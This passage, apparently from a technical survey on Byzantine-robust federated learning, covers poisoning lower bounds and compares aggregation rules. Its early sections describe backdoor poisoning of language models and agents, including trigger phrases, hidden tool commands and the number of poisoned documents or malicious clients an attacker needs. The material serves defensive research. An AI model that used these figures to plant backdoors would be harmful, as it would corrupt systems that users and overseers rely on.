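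Sun and colleagues' results are more reassuring. Their attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, but honest clients also held correctly labelled 7s by those people. The attack's success depended strongly on the fraction of malicious clients. It declined when that fraction fell below 1% and as the attacker targeted more writers. Both papers are consistent with the view that malicious clients compete mainly with honest clients who hold the same kind of input, as the two fake clients did in the digit experiment.

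The way a network learns may affect how noticeable a trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a simple model in which the attacker adds a pattern to some examples and changes their labels. If the network's internal features stay fixed, as in lazy training, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a pattern ten times as strong. If the network learns new features, the pattern needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Very wide networks may therefore be harder to backdoor than ordinary ones.

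### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, inserting documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, although the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

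This was ordinary centralised training, but if each malicious client in a federated system contributes n poisoned examples, the attacker needs about 250/n clients to reach the same count. The required number of examples can be higher. *SilentCall* (2026) covers backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands to software tools. In 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the pretraining experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data.

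| Examples per client (n) | Clients needed for 250 poisoned examples | Clients needed for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 13 | 50 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |

In a population of 500,000 clients, the 13 clients in the third row would be 0.0026% of the total, far below the 0.5–1% in the federated experiments. No experiment described here shows that an attack can succeed with such a small share of clients.

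The real number could be higher for three reasons. First, only clients that the server selects can do harm. If 5% of the population takes part during training, an attacker with 5 examples per client needs about 1,000 clients instead of 50. Second, the poisoned documents were long, averaging 1,680 tokens (word fragments). If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of times the trigger appears, the attacker would need about 21,000 posts of 20 tokens each. Third, the honest data contained no counterexamples to the trigger phrase, and an attacker who targets natural inputs can't rely on that.

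Backdoors may also fade after the attacker leaves. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and in a federated system honest clients provide such training in every round. Backdoors seem to fade more slowly when a larger share of clients is malicious. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), they became stronger and lasted longer as that share rose from 10% to 25%.

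However, the conversion assumes that malicious clients only alter their data. A client that makes up its own update can train on any number of poisoned examples, not just n, and can scale up the result to outweigh the rest of the cohort unless the server limits the size of updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced this attack, known as model replacement, for an attacker who controls only one or a few participants, such as phones infected with malware.

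Spreading poisoned examples over many small clients may help the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same training batch. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data for an attack to succeed. If 50 clients with 5 poisoned examples each were selected in 50 different rounds, they would provide 50 such steps.

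## Why adding more clients does not remove the damage

If a fixed fraction of clients is malicious and each client holds a fixed number of examples, no training method can reduce its error below a certain level, however many clients take part. Adding clients averages out the honest clients' sampling noise, but the number of malicious clients grows at the same rate, and they can all bias the model in the same direction.

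### Two coins that the server cannot tell apart

Qiao and Valiant proved this with coin flips. Suppose every honest client flips the same coin n times and reports the results, and the server estimates the probability of heads. The table shows an example with 100,000 clients, 10% of them malicious, two flips each (n = 2), and a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The honest counts are averages.

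| Result | Honest clients | Malicious clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 18,225 | 9,275 | 27,500 |
| One of each | 44,550 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Two tails | 27,225 | 275 | 27,500 |

If the coin instead lands heads 55% of the time, the honest counts for two heads and two tails change places. The attacker swaps its own two counts as well, so the totals stay the same and the server cannot tell a 45% coin from a 55% coin. If it guesses 50%, it is wrong by five percentage points either way, and any other guess is worse for one of the coins. Ten times as many clients would multiply every count by ten, and the server still could not tell the two coins apart.

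If every client had the same fair coin, half of them would get two matching flips. Here 55% do, so the server might notice that something is wrong. But honest clients with different coins would produce the same excess, and the server can't tell from it which way the attacker is pushing.

The general proof works as follows:

1. Take two coins with heads probabilities (1 − δ)/2 and (1 + δ)/2.
2. Compare the reports of n flips that the two coins produce, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the coins give to any event. For one flip it is δ. For n flips it is at most δ√(2n). (The evidence about which coin is in use, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up over the flips and is at most 4δ² per flip. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the sum.)
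3. Choose δ = α/√(2n), so that the reports differ by at most α.
4. For every possible report, take the larger of its two probabilities. These larger values add up to at most 1 + α, which is less than 1/(1 − α). Dividing them by their sum therefore gives a distribution that is everywhere at least 1 − α times the distribution of either coin.
5. Whichever coin is real, the honest clients supply a share 1 − α of this distribution and the malicious clients supply the rest.

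Both coins now lead to the same reports, so the server's estimate of the heads probability is off by at least δ/2 for at least one of them. Qiao and Valiant add up the errors over all outcomes, here heads and tails, which gives a total of at least δ.

They also allow honest clients to differ. Let η be the largest total variation distance between an honest client's distribution and the one the server wants to learn. Then no method can reliably get its error below

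$$2\eta+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2n}},$$

even with infinitely many clients.

The table gives this floor for α = 0.1 and η = 0. The last column uses exact probabilities for the two coins instead of the inequality in step 2, and shows the error the attack can actually force.

| Examples per client (n) | Floor from the formula | Exact value for the two coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.111 |
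| 8 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The formula is too low here by up to about a factor of two, and it overstates the benefit of a second flip. One head and one tail give no evidence about which coin a client has, so for these coins two flips per client are no better than one, and extra examples only start to protect at the third flip.

### How many clients are enough

With honest clients only, the error in learning the frequencies of d outcomes is about √(2(d − 1)/(πmn)), a result that Jain and Orlitsky (2019) cite in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*. It equals the floor α/√(2n) when the number of clients is

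$$m=\frac{4(d-1)}{\pi\alpha^2}.$$

Above a certain number of clients, the attacker can do more harm than sampling noise does. This threshold does not depend on how many examples each client has. With 10% malicious clients, it is about 127 clients for a coin flip and about 12,600 for a choice among 100 words.

In the earlier typing example, the pooled error for a million identical, honest people with four typos each was on the order of 0.005. If 10% of them are hostile, the error floor is 0.035, seven times as high.

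This assumes that the malicious fraction stays the same as the system grows. If an attacker has only ten clients, α is 10/m, and the floor falls in proportion to 1/m as honest clients join. At n = 1, it drops from 0.071 with 100 clients to 0.0007 with 10,000. Adding clients is therefore a good defence against an attacker with limited resources, unless the new clients are as likely to be malicious as the existing ones.

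The term 2η is present even without an attacker, because the theorem allows all honest clients to deviate from the target in the same direction. In that case, no amount of their data reveals the target. This problem goes away if the goal is only to estimate the average of the honest clients' distributions. An attacker can still hide among clients that really differ, however, which leads to a separate error floor set by gradient dissimilarity.

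### Rare inputs and classifiers

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) asked whether the same happens when the goal is to learn a classifier. They consider N clients with m examples each, and assume that honest clients all draw from one distribution. The set of candidate models only has to contain two that agree on one input and disagree on another.

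The proof uses a common input, which the two models label the same way, and a rare one, which they label differently. The rare input has probability α/(2n), where α is the fraction of malicious clients and n is the number of examples per client. With 1,000 clients holding five examples each, 100 of them malicious, the rare input makes up 1% of the data, and about 44 of the 900 honest clients hold it. The attacker has 44 of its clients copy those datasets but reverse the label of the rare input. Its other 56 clients send only common inputs with correct labels. The server then receives 44 datasets that give the rare input one label and 44 otherwise identical datasets that give it the other. It would receive the same collection if the opposite label were correct, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

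After allowing for the luck of the draw, Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that for any learning method there is a distribution on which its error exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha}{8n}$$

with probability above 1/20, although a perfect model exists. In the example this is 0.25%. The number of clients does not appear.

The floor can be higher for complex models. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for honest clients who agree on the labels but may have different inputs. In this setting, the floor is of order αv/n for some sets of models with VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs the models can label in every possible way. One can think of v as the number of separate rare inputs on which the attacker can create a tie. A flexible model trained on clients with very little data may therefore have a much higher floor than α/(8n).

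On the positive side, Konstantinov and colleagues proved that some method has an error, compared with the best available model, of at most order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n},$$

leaving out logarithms and assuming a set of models of fixed complexity. The first term is the usual sampling error for the pooled data. The second is the error of a client that learns alone, multiplied by α. With 1,000 clients, 10 examples each and α = 10%, the two terms add up to about 0.04, compared with 0.32 for learning alone. So honest clients can gain from working together even when some participants are malicious. With the constants in the theorem, and for many clients, this holds as long as α is below roughly a third.

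For each pair of clients, the method finds the model in the set whose average loss differs most between their two datasets, and uses that difference as the distance between them. The server keeps each client that is close enough to at least half of the others, then trains on the pooled data of the clients it kept. Since honest clients are in the majority, every kept client is close to at least one honest client and can do only limited harm. The server doesn't need to know α. But it needs access to the clients' datasets and has to search over all models in the set, so the method proves what is possible but isn't practical for federated learning.

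That bound applies when the attacker controls a fixed set of clients, such as phones it has infected. If the attacker sees everyone's data before choosing which clients to corrupt, the second term of the proven bound has α^(1/4) instead of α. Konstantinov and colleagues believe this weaker bound comes from their proof technique, not from the problem itself.

### What the boundary between clients tells the server

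A server could also throw all the examples together and run some robust training procedure on the result, without regard to who sent what. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that every such method can fail. For any of them there is a distribution on which the error exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

with probability above 1/20, however large m and n are. For α = 10% this is about 1.4%. Plain FedAvg with one local step over each client's full dataset belongs to this group, because its result depends only on the pooled examples.

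The proof again uses a rare input, but this time it has probability α/(2(1 − α)), or 5.6% for α = 10%. Suppose there are 1,000 clients with 1,000 examples each. The 900 honest clients hold about 50,000 copies of the rare input. The attacker's 100 clients together have 100,000 examples, so they can supply 50,000 copies with the wrong label, which leaves the two labels tied in the merged data.

The attack is obvious if the server keeps each client's contribution separate. An honest client has about 56 copies of the rare input, give or take 7, while the malicious clients need an average of 500 each to reach 50,000 in total. If they send only about 56 each to imitate honest clients, the honest label outnumbers the attacker's by nine to one.

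With one example per client, the same attack involves 50 honest clients who each send the rare input with the right label and 50 malicious clients who each send it with the wrong one. No client looks unusual, because a client with a single example has no mix of examples for the server to check. Knowing which client sent which example therefore doesn't help, and the problem is the same as learning from one partly corrupted dataset.

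Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li, which shows that no method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α) if an attacker can alter each example with probability α. For α = 10%, that limit is 11%. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that the limit rises to 2α, or 20%, if the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. More data does not lower either limit.

Two examples per client already create a weak boundary. In the coin example, it showed that too many clients had matching flips, but not which of them were lying.

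### The floor for gradients

Robust aggregation amounts to estimating the mean of the honest clients' gradients. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a floor for this task when every example is a normally distributed vector with d components, each with standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants and treating σ as one of them, any method has a constant probability of an error of at least

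$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}}.$$

The first term follows from the coin argument. A client's n examples form one vector with nd components, whose mean is the true mean repeated n times. If two candidate means are a distance Δ apart, the means of the long vectors are Δ√n apart. The attacker can hide the difference if the two distributions overlap enough, which is possible for Δ up to at least 2ασ/√n. At Δ = 2ασ/√n, an estimate halfway between the candidates is off by ασ/√n.

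For a model with one parameter, this error equals the shift that malicious clients cause in a plain average by sending values one standard deviation from the honest mean. No aggregation rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error for such a model.

When a model has many parameters, the server may be able to prevent most of the damage, although the floor of ασ/√n means it cannot prevent all of it. Malicious clients who push every parameter by one standard deviation shift the plain average by √d times the floor, where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, the shift is a thousand times the floor.

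The second term also matters for large models, because it stays above the first until the number of clients exceeds about d/α². For the next-word model with almost 5 million parameters and α = 10%, that would take about 500 million clients. In this worst case, the floor is never the main problem at a realistic number of clients, and adding more keeps reducing the error. Real gradients probably vary mostly in far fewer than d directions, which would make the floor matter at a much smaller number of clients.

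Yin and colleagues also showed that gradient descent with the trimmed mean, a robust rule, achieves the same dependence on α, m and n for strongly convex losses.

### Why some floors fall faster than others

The error floor falls as 1/n for classifiers and as 1/√n for coins and gradients, where n is the number of examples per client. The rates differ because a client's examples add up to evidence faster for classifiers.

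A single flip of a nearly fair coin gives little evidence of its bias. Heads and tails partly cancel, so the evidence in a batch of n flips grows only as √n. An attacker can hide a difference of order α/√n.

In the rare-input proof, honest labels are always right, so one honest example is enough to determine the rare input's label. The chance that a client holds this input is about n times the input's probability. The attacker can create a tie only if at most a fraction α of clients hold the input, so the input's probability can be at most of order α/n.

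Both cases can occur with coins. Suppose the server must decide whether a coin never lands heads or does so with a small probability q. A single genuine head rules out the first possibility. With α = 10%, the attacker can hide any q up to 0.111 at n = 1, 0.057 at n = 2, 0.015 at n = 8 and 0.0012 at n = 100. The error is the same as for the nearly fair coins in the earlier table at n = 1, but only about a twelfth as large at n = 100.

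More data per client therefore helps most when honest clients never contradict one another. In that case doubling n halves the floor, whereas with noisy data halving the floor takes four times as many examples per client. Next-word prediction is probably closer to the noisy case, since people often continue the same sentence in different ways. Konstantinov and colleagues give a lower bound of order α/n for every non-trivial set of models and an upper bound of order α/√n that also covers noisy labels, which leaves a gap between the two.

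### Algorithms that approach the floor

Qiao and Valiant gave a method whose error is at most a constant times the floor. For identical honest clients, the proven error bound is about 340 times the floor in the formula, although the method may do much better in practice. The guarantee requires α to be below 1/900. The method also takes time exponential in d, because it estimates the total probability of every possible subset of the d outcomes.

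Jain and Orlitsky found a method that runs in polynomial time and whose error is at most of order

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}},$$

once there are enough clients. It relies on a simple fact about honest reports. Pick any subset of outcomes, for example ten of the hundred words. If the subset has probability p, the fraction of an honest client's examples that fall into it has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Malicious clients who want to shift the overall mean by much more than the floor have to report fractions far from p, and this raises the variance above the expected value.

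The server looks for a subset whose variance is too high. Checking all 2^d subsets would take too long, so an approximation algorithm finds one whose excess variance is at least 56% of the largest. The server then deletes clients at random, with higher probabilities for those further from the median, until the subset's excess variance is small. It then looks for another subset. Each deletion removes a malicious client with probability at least 95%.

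This test cannot detect malicious clients at n = 1. Each client's fraction is then either 0 or 1, so the variance across clients always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall mean, and the excess is zero whatever the malicious clients send.

In simulations with 200 outcomes, 1,000 examples per client and 40% malicious clients, the method's error first fell as clients joined and then levelled off. The error kept falling for an ideal method that was given the identities of the malicious clients. The most harmful attack used a false distribution at a moderate distance from the true one, because the server easily detected distant ones and close ones did little damage. Clients with 1,000 examples are not small, however, and the proven guarantee is of little use for small ones. With the constants in the proof and α = 10%, the guaranteed error bound is below 2, the largest possible error, only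 if each client has at least 128 examples.

The main result of *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) concerns distributions with a known shape, such as demand that falls steadily as the price rises. For arbitrary distributions, the required number of clients grows at least in proportion to d. Knowing the shape reduces this growth to a power of log d but does not lower the floor.

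*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extended the approach to continuous data and to classifiers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, getting near the floor takes on the order of v/α² clients, where v is again the VC dimension. If v is roughly the number of parameters, a model with 5 million parameters needs about 500 million clients at α = 10%, as in the calculation for gradients. The general method is not computationally efficient either, but the paper includes an efficient version for classifiers that divide a single numerical input into intervals.

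### Assumptions a practitioner could break

In the proofs for coins and classifiers, malicious clients send ordinary-looking datasets, so data poisoning is enough to cause the damage. Hardware or cryptography that forces every client to train correctly on its data would not stop these attacks. More training rounds do not lower the floor either if clients keep using the same examples. The floor also applies to a server that sees only gradients, because it has less information than the theorems allow.

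The server could break the tie with data it trusts. In the coin problem, it has to choose between two coins whose heads probabilities differ by α/√(2n). About

$$\frac{2n}{\alpha^2}$$

trusted flips are enough to choose correctly 84% of the time. With α = 10%, that is 200 flips if clients have one example each and 20,000 if they have 100. A small trusted sample is therefore most useful when clients are small, because their floor is high enough for the sample to improve on. But the sample has to come from the same distribution as the clients' data. If the server could easily collect such data, it might not need federated learning.

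Another option is to wait until each client has more independent examples, if the server can link a client's visits. Combining several small clients into one large one does not have the same effect. Suppose 1% of clients are malicious and each client has one example. About 22% of random groups of 25 clients then contain a malicious client. If one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's report, the floor rises from 0.007 to 0.031, even though each group has 25 examples.

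Sometimes it helps even if only some clients have more data. In *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) study the case where each client's data follow one of k unknown linear rules. Earlier methods could learn the rules mostly from very small clients, but they also needed some medium-sized clients with about √k examples each, and a few outliers could ruin the result. The new method tolerates outliers and needs only order log k examples from each medium-sized client. Many small clients can thus partly replace larger ones in identifying the rules. But they cannot remove the attacker's influence, because with one rule and a constant input the task becomes mean estimation, where the floor of order α/√n applies.

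## Robust aggregation rules and their bias on small samples

A robust aggregation rule replaces the server's average with an aggregate that a minority of updates cannot change much. No rule can reduce the error below the floor of order α/√n, but some come much closer to it than others. Several also introduce error even when every client is honest, and this error is largest when clients hold few examples.

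The plain average offers no protection against a malicious client. Suppose four honest clients training a two-parameter model send (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 3), whose average is (2, 2). A fifth, malicious client can make the server compute (−2, −2) by sending (−18, −18). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can control the result in this way under any fixed weighting that gives every client some weight.

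### Five rules on five updates

Now let the malicious client send (12, 12), which moves the plain average to (4, 4). The main robust rules work as follows:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The first parameter has the values 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12, and the second has 1, 1, 3, 3 and 12, so the result is (2, 3).
- The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest fraction β of the values of each parameter and averages the rest. With β = 20% it discards one value at each end.
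- Krum selects one of the updates it receives. If the server expects f malicious clients, it adds up each update's squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. With f = 1 that is (1, 1), whose two nearest neighbours are at squared distances 1 and 4.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) computes it with a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average and gives distant updates less weight.
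- Centered clipping starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each update x_i can pull away from it:

$$v+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Big).$$

With v = (0, 0) and τ = 5, clipping shortens the malicious update to (3.54, 3.54) and leaves the others alone.

| Rule | Result | Distance from (2, 2) | What the server must set | Computation grows as |
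|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (4, 4) | 2.83 | nothing | md |
| Median | (2, 3) | 1.00 | nothing | md |
| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 2.33) | 0.47 | β, at least α | md |
| Krum | (1, 1) | 1.41 | f, with 2f + 2 < m | m²d |
| Geometric median | (2.14, 2.16) | 0.21 | nothing | md per pass |
| Centered clipping | (2.31, 2.31) | 0.43 | v and τ | md |

If the malicious client sent (1200, 1200), the average would be (241.6, 241.6), and the other five results would stay the same to two decimal places. The ranking in the table depends on the example, and clipping also depends on its settings. A radius of 1 would shorten all five updates and give (0.68, 0.68).

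Some rules need a minimum number of clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) points out that with four hospitals, one of them malicious, Krum is not valid and the trimmed mean is identical to the median.

Krum's original guarantee also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the spread of honest clients' gradients. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be about 21 times as long as a typical honest client's deviation from it. If σ² = 100, the required length is about 208 with one example per client and 21 with 100 examples per client. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near the optimum, so the guarantee eventually stops applying, however many examples each client has.

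Newer guarantees have the form

$$\|\text{result}-\text{honest average}\|^2\le \kappa\cdot(\text{average squared distance of honest updates from their average}).$$

When all clients draw from one distribution, the quantity in brackets is about σ²/n, so the guarantee weakens as n falls. Choosing one honest client at random would give κ = 1 on average. The table uses the formulas that *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists for each rule. The Krum formula comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and applies to a slightly altered version of Krum.

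| Rule | κ with no malicious clients | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, β = α | 0 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Centered clipping, ideal radius | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Median or geometric median | 4 | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 6 | 6.06 | 6.75 |

The ideal clipping radius depends on how much the honest clients' updates vary, which the server doesn't know. For the median and Krum, the coefficient κ in the error bound stays well above zero even when no client attacks. Its exact values may overstate the error, but both rules do introduce some error without an attack.

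### What the median deletes

Suppose each honest client has one example, and a certain coordinate of the gradient is 1 for the 30% of clients whose example contains a particular word and 0 for everyone else. The mean is 0.3, but the median is 0. A trimmed mean that cuts 20% from each end keeps zeros from 50% of the clients and ones from 10%, so it returns

$$\frac{0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.167.$$

If this is the only coordinate that varies, Krum and the geometric median also return 0. These rules therefore discard a minority of clients' information about the word, even though there is no attacker. Adding more clients in the same proportions does not change the result.

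More examples per client help. If a word appears in a fraction p of all examples, it has no effect on the median until more than half of the clients have at least one example containing it, which takes about 0.69/p examples per client. For a word in one of every 1,000 examples, that is 693. The word begins to affect the 20% trimmed mean at 224 examples per client.

Limiting the range of the values can work better than trimming. If 20% of all clients in the 30% example are malicious, they can move the trimmed mean anywhere from 0.067 to 0.4. If the server instead forces every value into the range from 0 to 1 and takes the plain average, they can only move the result between 0.24 and 0.44. The largest error is 0.14, compared with 0.23 for the trimmed mean.

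Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, found the same problem in training without attackers. They unbalanced the MNIST digits so that half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. They divided the images among 16 clients, each of which computed its gradient on one image at a time. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of images in the two most common classes. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were unaffected, the latter perhaps because the paper's version removes one value at each end per malicious client, and here there were none.

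They also proved that there are convex problems on which ordinary training converges but these three rules do not, however many clients take part.

### Skewed averages and the 1/n term

Values don't have to be 0 or 1 for the median to go wrong. For gradient descent with the median on strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues proved an error bound that, for a fixed number of parameters, is of order

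$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac1n.$$

The first two terms match the lower bound. The third comes from skewness, the asymmetry of a distribution. In a skewed distribution, the median differs from the mean by roughly the standard deviation times the skewness, divided by 6. The standard deviation and skewness of a client's average over n examples both fall as 1/√n, so the difference falls as 1/n.

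If a coordinate's values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and each client averages n examples, the median of the clients' averages is too low by 0.31 at n = 1, 0.033 at n = 10 and 0.0033 at n = 100. At n = 1, if 10% of clients are malicious and shift their values by one standard deviation, they move the plain average by 0.1, which is less than the median's bias. The median is still safer against an attacker who sends enormous values.

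The skewness term is smaller than the term for random error, 1/√(mn), only when the number of examples per client, n, is larger than the number of clients, m. With 1,000 clients, each would need more than 1,000 examples.

The theorem barely applies to clients with one example. It requires

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdots)}{m(1-\alpha)}}+0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n}<\frac12,$$

where S is an upper limit on the gradient's absolute skewness, a measure that is never below 1. At n = 1 the last term is therefore at least 0.4748. That leaves about 0.025 for the other two, so fewer than 2.5% of clients can be malicious, and m has to be far larger than d.

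The trimmed mean avoids the separate 1/n term under two conditions. First, the probability of extreme gradient values must fall at least exponentially with their size. Second, β must be at least α, the fraction of malicious clients, so the server needs to know an upper limit on α. The error is then of order β/√n + 1/√(mn). The bias remains, but it is included in the β/√n term. In the exponential example with n = 1, trimming 10% at each end gives a result 0.17 too low.

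A small β keeps this bias low, but small cohorts can force the server to choose a large β. In the earlier example, with 26 clients per round and 10% of the population malicious, the rule had to tolerate 11 malicious updates. A trimmed mean would then discard 22 of the 26 values and average the middle four, which makes it almost a median.

### Models with many parameters

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. If an attacker can cause a small error in every parameter, the total error grows as √d, where d is the number of parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives bounds that include d. The last column shows the term due to malicious clients, without constants, for a million parameters, α = 10% and one example per client.

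| Rule | Error due to malicious clients | Other error | First term in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | α√d/√n | d/√(mn) + √d/n | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | αd/√n | d/√(mn) | 100,000 |
| Iterative filtering | √α/√n | √d/√(mn) | 0.32 |
| Lower bound for any rule | α/√n | √d/√(mn) | 0.1 |

The extra √d for the trimmed mean probably comes from the proof. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the median and the trimmed mean the same dependence on d.

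Iterative filtering handles all parameters together. The server looks for a direction in which the updates vary too much, then removes or down-weights the updates furthest out in that direction. Jain and Orlitsky's method works similarly, but it looks for a subset of outcomes instead of a direction.

Suppose honest noise is equally large in every direction, and 10% of clients shift each of a million parameters by one standard deviation. No single parameter looks unusual, but the variance in the direction of the shift is about 90,000 times the honest variance. With 1,000 clients, chance alone produces about 1,060 times the honest variance in some direction, so the server has to tolerate that much variance. To stay hidden, the attacker must make the shift about nine times smaller. If honest gradients vary mainly in a few directions, an attacker can hide a shift in those directions more easily.

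Filtering requires a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues put it at order αm²d³, and d³ is about 10²¹ for a ResNet18. They note that faster solvers could reduce the computation to roughly md. Filtering is more practical when clients train only a small part of the model, such as a prompt with 2,048 parameters. Some of Zhu and colleagues' protocols first average the updates in random groups, a step called bucketing.

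Filtering's error contains a √α term, while the lower bound for normally distributed gradients contains α, which is ten times smaller than √α at α = 1%. If we only know that the gradients have bounded variance, no method can improve on √α. For gradients with fewer extreme values, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* cites Hopkins and Li (2019) as evidence that no fast algorithm can have the best dependence on both α and d.

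A small amount of trusted data can help with the directions that filtering leaves uncertain. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Zhao and Wan (2023) use clients' updates in most directions, and clean examples held by the server in the few directions where the updates disagree too much. The method can work even when most clients are malicious, but the attacker must not know the clean examples. Otherwise it could place a mirror image of the honest updates on the other side of their average, and the server couldn't tell the two groups apart.

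### Clients with different amounts of data

Weighting clients by dataset size can defeat a robust rule even when every client reports its size honestly. In one of the medical datasets Malkani tested, one of the six hospitals has 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median or geometric median then returns that hospital's update in every round, whatever the other five send, because their combined weight is only 46.6%.

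Malkani found that the unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and clipping reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, even when there was no attack. On the heart disease data this was the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, but on the other two datasets the larger institutions lost influence.

The Huber-loss method, which Zhao, Yu and Wan presented at AAAI 2024, takes dataset size into account in a different way. The server chooses the point s that minimises

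$$\sum_{i=1}^m n_i\,\phi_i(\|s-x_i\|),$$

where φ_i grows as the square of the distance up to a threshold T_i and in a straight line beyond it. Nearby updates therefore count as in an average and distant ones as in a geometric median. The threshold is

$$T_i=T_0+\frac{M}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

so a client with one example may be much further from the others than a client with 100 before the rule limits its pull. The thresholds are wide enough to include most honest updates, which avoids much of the median's bias. In the 30% example, any threshold of at least 0.7 gives the correct answer of 0.3.

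For small α and a fixed number of parameters, the error is of order α√(m/N) + 1/√N, ignoring logarithms, where N is the total number of examples. This is the same order as if every client held N/m examples. The error also grows as √d. The server doesn't need α, but it needs a rough estimate of the honest clients' noise to set M. In the guarantee, α is the malicious share of clients or of examples, whichever is larger, so an attacker can still benefit from reporting false dataset sizes.

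The method was tested on a regression with 50 parameters and 500 clients, each holding 20 examples. With 20% of the clients malicious, it worked well against all four attacks tried, including one designed specifically against it.

### Dropping updates or estimating who is honest

Wang, Sheng and colleagues proved that minimising the Huber loss is equivalent to centered clipping. Under either method, a distant malicious update pulls on the result with constant strength, and this pull can add up over repeated steps. In the example with five updates, one clipping step gave (2.31, 2.31), but repeating it with the same radius leads to (2.88, 2.88).

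Their own rule ignores every update further than τ from the current point:

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1m\sum_{\|x_i-v\|\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

Starting from (0, 0) with τ = 5, the rule ignores the malicious update and converges to exactly (2, 2). On MNIST with 20 clients, 5 of them malicious, its lowest average accuracy across six attacks was 95.0%, compared with 88.1% for the median. Ignoring distant updates is less useful against subtle attacks. With 7 malicious clients using the "a little is enough" attack, the rule scored 91.5%, compared with 94.3% for the Huber rule.

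The rule could fail badly when each client has only one example. To set τ, the server estimates how much honest clients' updates vary, using the median update and the median distance from it. In the 30% example, both are 0. If the server starts from the median, τ is also 0, and the rule ignores every client that has seen the word. The experiments did not test this case, because the MNIST clients held about 3,000 images each.

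*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each client is honest, averages the updates with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the result settles. The rule doesn't need an estimate of the number of malicious clients, which may change from round to round. The algorithm as printed starts every probability at exactly 1, and its formula then never changes them, so an implementation has to start lower. The rule also assumes that all honest updates have the same variance, so a client with one unusual example would probably get a low weight.

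Other guarantees make no assumption about how honest updates are distributed. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus and Milentijević, 2026) requires the result to lie in or near the smallest ball that encloses the honest updates. This rules out results far outside the range of the honest updates, but not the small-sample bias. In the 30% example, the ball is the whole range from 0 to 1, so the median, 0, satisfies the condition.

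### Momentum needs clients that return

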